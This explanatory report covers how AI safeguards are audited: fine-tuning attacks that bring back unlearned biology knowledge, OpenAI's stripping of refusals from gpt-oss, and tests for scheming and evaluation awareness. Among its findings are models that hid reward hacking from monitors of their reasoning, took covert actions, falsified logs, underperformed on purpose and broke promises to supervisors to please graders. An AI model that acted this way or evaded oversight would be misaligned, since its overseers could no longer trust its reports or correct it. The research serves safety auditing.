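Guessing would score about 25%, so most of these models appeared to lack the knowledge under ordinary questioning. Prompt attacks recovered little of the accuracy that representation rerouting had removed, but tampering restored about nine-tenths of it. Only tamper attack resistance withstood tampering, and it left a model that could hardly hold a conversation.

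To weigh removal against this kind of damage, Che and colleagues gave each method a score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − guessing)

A method that removed only the unwanted knowledge would score 1. Tamper attack resistance scores (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45 = 0.09, while representation rerouting scores (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 0.96. But the score measures only how a model behaves before anyone tampers with it, so a developer who relied on it would have picked representation rerouting, which fine-tuning undoes.

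Fine-tuning also undoes the safeguard quickly. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that climbs from 26% to 46% may therefore have regained test-taking shortcuts like this one rather than any knowledge of biology. Scores in the sixties are much harder to explain this way.

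### Recovered or relearned

A more serious objection is that the models may have learned the answers afresh, since two of the three fine-tuning attacks used biology papers. The ability returned quickly, which is evidence against this, but without a baseline nobody can say whether it returned too quickly to have been learned.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by retraining the model on some of the facts targeted for unlearning and testing it on others. In one experiment, they applied an unlearning method to the years of major twentieth-century events, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers and could only have undone a general tendency to withhold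 them.

Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer (1948) only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. In the language of information theory, the weights and the answer must have zero mutual information. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the facts held back from retraining:

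recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had still regained about 83% of the original's score above guessing.

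The researchers checked their method on invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them got only 31.2% of the held-back ones right after retraining on the rest, so the retraining itself revealed little about them. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. So removal can work on facts that a model learned late, in fine-tuning. An auditor who tests an unlearning method on made-up facts taught this way may overestimate how well it works.

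The test is better at detecting hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others, even though the model still contained them. The test also doesn't work for skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide that ability into two parts so that practising one doesn't help with the other.

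To test whether a safeguard removed a skill, the auditor needs to compare the model with one that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they gave both models the same further training in Korean, the originally bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

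This is the clearest evidence that input-output tests can miss a hidden ability. The two models gave nearly the same outputs, and only retraining showed that one of them had kept its ability to use Korean.

Researchers have since used the same control on other kinds of model, with mixed results. In *UNO* (2025), which tests image generators, every unlearned model regained more of what it had lost than the never-trained model did for celebrity faces, but less for handwritten digits. So a method can pass on one kind of material and fail on another. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store networks of facts, repeats the control's training three times to measure how much its result varies by chance. After every removal method, the model rebounded more than all three controls.

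### Leaving the material out of training

A never-trained control is expensive for a large language model because it requires training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models close in size to the Llama model above. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter, a simple keyword search, removed 8–9% of documents and caused no visible loss on general tests.

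The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Steps differ in size between studies, and Che and colleagues attacked different models. Even so, if a model that has never seen the material learns so little in 10,000 steps, relearning is a poor explanation for an ability that returned after 16 steps in their study.

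O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. This quickly undid representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A model could hardly have learned specialised virology from such text, so the models with circuit breaking must already have contained that knowledge.

Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking mostly stopped this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can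 be rude without knowing anything in particular.

Running 10,000 steps also takes little computing power. The attack took less than a day on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. They point out that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which may be too much for an amateur but not for a government.

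Their models were also weak for their size, so it is unclear whether filtering would protect a stronger one. Some evidence is encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, and *DETER* (2026) summarises its result as protection that gets stronger as models grow. *DETER* also measures how much retraining a protected model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, which is more informative than a count of steps survived. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach to models that work with proteins instead of text.

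### Defences that work in their authors' tests

O'Brien and colleagues tested their safeguard with attacks they designed themselves, and such tests have a poor record in this field. A 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, one of their co-authors, found that papers on tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood several hundred steps.

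Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests, *TAMPERBENCH*, to deal with this. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 models with public weights, five of which had extra defences. The safeguard they tested was refusal, which is meant to stop a model from using an ability, not to remove the ability. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

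That last condition guards against a misleading harm measure. Without it, the most harmful version of one model readily answered harmful requests, but its general knowledge score had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model would comply with a request for help with a weapon, but its help would probably be useless.

Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The researchers applied seven published defences to each of three models, and none of the 21 resulting versions withstood the full set of attacks without losing much of its ability. The defence that came closest on one model reduced that model's average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

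The results originally reported for these defences may still be accurate, because several of the methods were designed for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a gentler form of fine-tuning, with fewer steps and very little harmful material. After they tuned one defence against this attack, it cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence they tuned got the score below 0.82. The number of steps a defence survives is therefore weak evidence of its robustness unless the attacker was trying hard. *TAMPERBENCH*'s experiments did not cover filtered training data, so they neither confirm nor undermine the 10,000-step result.

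### OpenAI's worst-case test before release

A developer about to publish a model's weights has more reason to care how capable an attacker could make the model, and at what cost, than whether the attacker would be recovering an ability or teaching a new one. OpenAI tried to estimate that capability and cost before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified its larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might. The company assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less able. It then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser,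 and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

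OpenAI also compared the biology version with other open models, to see what releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. The biology version scored highest on most tests, usually by a small margin. OpenAI had not given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data. It did not test the effect of putting that material back, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge might make the model more capable.

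OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one between filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Still, it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the material on a subject to keep a model from learning it.

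OpenAI says the fine-tuning took so many resources that it asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead of repeating the work. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft paper, details of the training data and earlier results from o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. SecureBio also tested the biology version and found that it scored about the same as o3 on automated tests but was less reliable overall.

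The review improved the experiment. After METR (2025) asked for further checks on a test of laboratory procedures, OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran every model. But the reviewers could propose only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

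The reviewers never learned what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but did not share them. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached that level. Outsiders could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not whether it had judged the results by a sensible standard.

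### Models whose weights users cannot change

Most people use the leading chatbots through an app or a website and can't retrain the underlying models, so they, or a regulator, could reasonably ask why it matters that fine-tuning would bring an ability back.

Tampering tests are useful even for closed models, partly because thieves can steal the weights and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The stronger argument is that tampering can indicate whether a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Che and colleagues compared two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers with five prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning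 did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem because nearly all of the models are snapshots from eight training runs that began with the same Llama model, which makes them closer to eight cases than to 65. A smaller experiment on nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, showed the same tendency, but all nine were also versions of that Llama model.

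Fine-tuning is also a very cautious guide to what prompt attacks can achieve. The best prompt attack took representation rerouting to 28%, while the best tampering attack took it to 66%. A prompt that closes this gap may or may not exist. Gentler tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text, tracked the success of prompts more closely. The researchers used results from four of the other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. Including tampering attacks gave a small but useful improvement over using prompt attacks alone, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

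Tampering with a closed model is most informative when even intensive fine-tuning fails to bring back a dangerous ability, because a clever prompt will probably fail too. If fine-tuning does bring the ability back, the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks it, and has to show that other safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, would stop someone who found the right prompt. Outsiders can rarely run this test because they need permission to fine-tune the model without the usual safeguards.

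## Comparing language models with and without a behavioural fix

Most fixes leave a model's abilities alone and try to change what it tends to do with them. For example, a developer may want to stop a coding model from cheating on tests of its code, or stop a model that screens job applicants from taking account of race. An auditor learns little about such a fix by fine-tuning a lost ability back into the model, because the fixed model can still cheat. The auditor has to count how often the model misbehaves with and without the fix. That count can fall because the model has stopped mentioning what it does or has recognised the test, and it may still misbehave in ordinary use.

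### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, the *chain of thought*, for signs of misconduct such as *reward hacking*, in which a model in training earns a high grade without doing the task. For example, it might write code that detects the grader's tests and returns the expected answers.

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for such shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes this as an accident and gives the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small, and Google did not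 use it for any product.

| What Google measured | Change from the start of training to the end |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related words | Fell by 61% of its starting value |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% of their starting value |
| Hacks the model did not mention, as a share of all hacks | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks. The share of hacks that the model mentioned is a separate measure, which fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the telltale features, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that a reader of the reasoning could have caught would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had more than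 halved.

Google also had a comparable control run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. The hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. The control run doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on, whatever happens to its reasoning. Google held both runs and chose the features that counted as signs of hacking, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

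*CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a similar but deliberate experiment at OpenAI, in which researchers used a second model to check an agent's reasoning for signs of hacking and made its verdict part of the agent's reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but with more of it they learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Penalizing reasoning can therefore work for a while, but it gradually makes the monitor less reliable for detecting when the penalty has stopped working.

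### Hiring decisions in simple and realistic tests

A model can also leave the real reason for a decision out of its reasoning without any penalty of this kind. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, noticed this while comparing two fixes for hiring bias. They gave language models real CVs from information technology applicants and asked whether to offer an interview. They changed only the names on the CVs, to suggest that an applicant was Black or White, or a man or a woman. They measured harm as the difference in interview rates between the groups.

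The first fix was an instruction in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. In simple tests like those in earlier studies, the instructions brought the gaps close to zero.

The researchers then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model with public weights, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top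 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part.)

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Phrases about welcoming people of all backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture might have encouraged this. But the gap was about as large after the researchers removed those phrases. An employer who had checked the instructions only in the simple tests would have had no warning of a gap in either direction.

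Comparing otherwise identical CVs revealed the effect of race and gender on the models' decisions, but reading their reasoning did not. In conditions where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned the signal there either.

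The second fix edits the model's internal activity, which at each layer of the model is a long list of numbers. The researchers first ran the model on short invented scenarios and averaged its activity separately for Black and White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction that separates the groups. While the model reads a real application, the edit moves its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

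edited activity = activity − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

In an invented example where the White average on this direction is 3 and the Black average is −1, the edit would set every applicant's value to the midpoint, 1, and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for gender, at every layer and for every token.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5, including in the realistic tests. It also worked on a signal the researchers had not used to build it. They took the names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that advantage. A college can also suggest prestige or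 region, but an edit built from racial signals in unrelated scenarios would probably have done less if race had not been the cause.

Karvonen and Marks also looked for side effects. On a standard test of general knowledge, the edit lowered scores by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on three models and by 3.7 on the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. In tests where a model had shown no bias, its overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which deleted the direction instead of moving activity to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Checking for such damage is essential because a broken model that rejects everyone has no gap between groups. A milder version of this problem is *levelling down*, in which a fix closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. To detect it, an auditor needs each group's interview rate as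 well as the difference between them.

The edit worked better than instructions, but it requires white-box access, so the researchers could try it only on four models with public weights. They could test only instructions on the commercial models. Their tests usually left out a detailed job description, which made them less realistic than real hiring, and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

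### Training against covert behaviour

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an effect researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This matters most for fixes against *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, because a scheming model has a reason to look harmless during tests.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on written rules against covert action and deception, and taught them to reason from those rules before acting. They then compared each model before and after this training on 26 kinds of test that differed from it. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.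 OpenAI controlled the models and the training, and it gave Apollo's researchers access to both versions of each model and to their reasoning.

The trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that a scenario looked like a test. Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning to describe a scenario as either a test or real. Covert actions became rarer when it was described as a test and more common when it was described as real. They concluded that awareness of being tested might explain part of the fall in covert actions after training, but they could not say how much.

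The measured rate of misbehaviour combines two kinds of scenario:

measured rate = (share taken for tests × rate in those) + (share taken for real × rate in those)

Suppose a model classifies 20% of scenarios as tests and the rest as real, and misbehaves in 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 1% + 12% = 13%. If training only raises the share it classifies as tests to 90%, the measured rate falls to 4.5% + 1.5% = 6%, even though the model is just as likely as before to misbehave when it classifies a scenario as real.

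The same formula limits how much awareness can explain. If suspicion makes a model behave better, the untrained o3 must have misbehaved in at least 13% of the scenarios it took for real, because 13% is its average over all scenarios. If the trained model misbehaved at that same rate when it took a scenario for real, its overall rate of 0.4% means it took at most 0.4 ÷ 13 ≈ 3% of scenarios for real. This bound is rough because the tests differ, but it implies that awareness could explain the whole fall only if the trained model suspected nearly every scenario. It is much more plausible that awareness explains part of the fall.

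An auditor can't tell how often a model is aware of being tested by counting how often it mentions tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Awareness that grows during ordinary training

Evaluation awareness can also come from sources other than fixes. In a follow-up with Apollo, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines versions of o3 saved while OpenAI was training it to be more capable, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. A version from early in training is therefore a poor control for a later fix, because awareness may have risen in between for other reasons.

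The follow-up also counts a broader habit, *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. OpenAI compared a late version from the capability training with the o3 it released:

| Test | Metagaming, before → released | Misaligned actions, before → released |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
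| Underperforming on purpose to avoid a penalty for high scores | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the test for falsifying logs, the released model almost always behaved correctly and rarely mentioned being watched. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or may have learned not to voice its metagaming, and OpenAI cannot yet tell which. Google's run is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The fall in misaligned actions is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in what Google's model said, because OpenAI's model did stop falsifying logs in this test. However, it might still start again where it expects no monitoring.

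Deliberate underperformance increased on both measures. Much else changed between the two versions, so the increase isn't necessarily a side effect of alignment training. Reporting only an average over many tests could hide such a result behind the large improvement on another test.

Ordinary use gives models fewer reminders of a grader. OpenAI flagged and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The sample involved different models, and most of it gave them nothing to falsify, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the table. But if stated metagaming roughly indicates how often models suspect a test, a fix that works by raising that suspicion would rarely operate in a normal conversation.

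### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test why a model behaves well. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model could keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the work.

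| Version of o3, before safety training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in the documents, so the gap must come from what they had learned about the grader and OpenAI's leaders. Both copies of the later version mostly did what the grader rewarded, even though the leaders wanted the opposite. Both copies of the earlier version kept the promise more often than not, whatever the grader rewarded. The later version would have scored well on a conventional honesty test with a grader that rewards honesty.

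The method avoids some of the problems caused by evaluation awareness because the prompt does not mention the grader's preference. When the researchers included it, some models identified the prompt as a trap and chose whatever they predicted the evaluators wanted to see. To validate the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

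These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how the released model behaves. But an auditor could test a model under opposite beliefs, both before and after a fix. If the fix had only taught the model what graders like, the gap between its behaviour under the two beliefs would remain. There is some reason to expect this, because Højmark and colleagues report that the 2025 training against covert behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

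Other training appears to have carried over better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields the training had not covered. The gains persisted when people or programs pressed the model to misbehave. These are the right kind of tests, because a model that had learned only the right answers to its training scenarios would fail them. A model that had learned a general habit of pleasing graders could still pass, so an auditor would also want the belief test.

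### Whether a test can rule out concealment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces its newest generation of models, includes a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

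According to the same document, Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable everywhere.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further. It argues that Astra solves harder problems than Sol with far less written reasoning, so it may be more aware of tests but mention them less. Forkast reports that Apollo found statements of test awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. On this view, the drop is not reassuring, because a model that had only become less likely to mention its awareness would produce the same trend.

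A sufficiently capable scheming model would pass every test it recognised, so no set of good results could distinguish it from a model whose fix had worked. This general objection is logically correct, and it is becoming more relevant in practice. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could improve their ability to control what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

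But the objection assumes a model that recognises every test and never misbehaves in one. A good test result still rules out all the models that would have misbehaved. An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic scenarios, or can interfere with recognition directly. According to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company did the latter with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from conversations, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Anthropic had earlier suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested, which also made misaligned actions more likely in some cases.

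If a model misbehaves more after an edit that suppresses its awareness of being tested, this is evidence that the awareness had been making it look better than it was. The edit might also have damaged the model's judgement in some other way, so an auditor should repeat the test with an unrelated edit of the same size. If behaviour doesn't change after the original edit, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might also represent tests in ways the edit didn't suppress.

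Without an experiment like this, a test may show very little. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not treat the result as much evidence either way.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence instead. A developer would have to show that training never rewarded the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to while working inside the company, and that monitors would have noticed the reasoning behind any attempt. A model that fooled the tests would then also have to avoid any attempt during months of real work, or make one without being noticed. The four claims are not fully independent, because a model that could hide its reasoning would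 weaken both of the last two. In November, Apollo announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI to examine all four claims (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Detecting lies from a model's internal activity might provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes, but this also requires access that few outsiders have.

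## Testing a platform's mitigation from outside with matched pairs

Anyone can buy an ad, so outsiders can experiment on an advertising platform without its owner's help. If one of the advertiser's settings determines whether a mitigation applies, an auditor can run the same ad twice, once with the mitigation and once without, and compare who sees each copy. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Southern California tested the Variance Reduction System this way. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built the system to even out who sees the housing ads it shows.

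### Why Meta had to change how it delivers ads

This was Meta's second fix. The first came in 2019, when it settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, by removing options that let housing advertisers target people by characteristics such as race. It also changed a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audiences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the old and new versions in a 2022 audit and found that demographic bias persisted.

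Meta's software selects which people in an advertiser's target audience see an ad. Earlier audits had found that it delivered housing and job ads unevenly by race and gender even when the target audience was balanced.

The Justice Department sued Meta over ad targeting and delivery in June 2022, and the two sides settled at once. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to reduce differences in delivery by sex and estimated race. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Meta chose to retire Special Ad Audiences for job and credit ads too, as Cormican (2022) told developers in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. In January 2023, Meta launched the new system for housing ads and said it would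 extend it to job and credit ads, according to Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023).

### How the system changes an auction

Whenever Meta has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf without telling them what it bid for each person.

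Suppose Meta bids $5 for a housing ad with a quality score of 0.05. It predicts that a particular woman has a 4% chance of clicking and a particular man has a 2% chance. The ad is worth 5 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the woman and 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15 for the man. If the best rival ad is worth 0.20 in both auctions, only the woman sees the housing ad, even though the advertiser wanted to reach both.

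The Variance Reduction System applies an additional multiplier to the bid. With a multiplier of 2, the ad's value for the man rises to 0.25 and he sees it too. With a multiplier of 0.7, its value for the woman falls to 0.19 and neither of them sees it. Both changes make delivery more equal, but only the first shows the ad to someone who otherwise wouldn't have seen it.

A machine-learning model decides whether to adjust each bid up or down. Its inputs are the latest measurement of how uneven the ad's delivery has been and a string of numbers that summarises the viewer. Meta does not give it the viewer's race or gender. Meta trained the model to predict which adjustment would reduce the unevenness.

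### The number Meta had to reduce

The settlement measures unevenness in *impressions*. Each time an ad appears on a screen counts as one impression, even if the same person has already seen it. For each ad, Meta compares two sets of shares. The *delivery ratio* is the share of the ad's impressions that went to a group. The *eligible ratio* is the share that the group would get if the ad followed the general flow of advertising. To calculate it, Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and counts all the ads of any kind that they saw in the previous 30 days. The harm measure, which the settlement calls variance (it is unrelated to variance in statistics), is half the sum of the differences:

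variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but 0.4 of an ad's impressions go to men and 0.6 to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and race. It takes sex from users' profiles and uses surnames and postcodes to estimate race in four categories: White, Hispanic, African American and other.

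The baseline depends on how many ads each group has already seen, so a group that spends less time on the platform, or that advertisers in general have ignored, gets a smaller baseline share of housing ads. Suppose an ad is aimed at 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but the women use Facebook more and saw 300 ads each last month, while the men saw 200. The eligible ratio is then 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, and an ad delivered in those proportions has a variance of zero. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a summary for the legal advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends setting fairness goals that don't depend on past ad delivery.

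Meta had to meet targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below 10% or 5%, rather than bring every ad below a fixed variance. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the coverage Meta reported in two periods of 2024.

| Variance | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
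|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

A second set of slightly lower targets covers all housing ads with at least 300 impressions, which Meta also met. Smaller ads don't count.

### What the paid reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify these figures. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and pays its fees. The Justice Department agreed to the choice.

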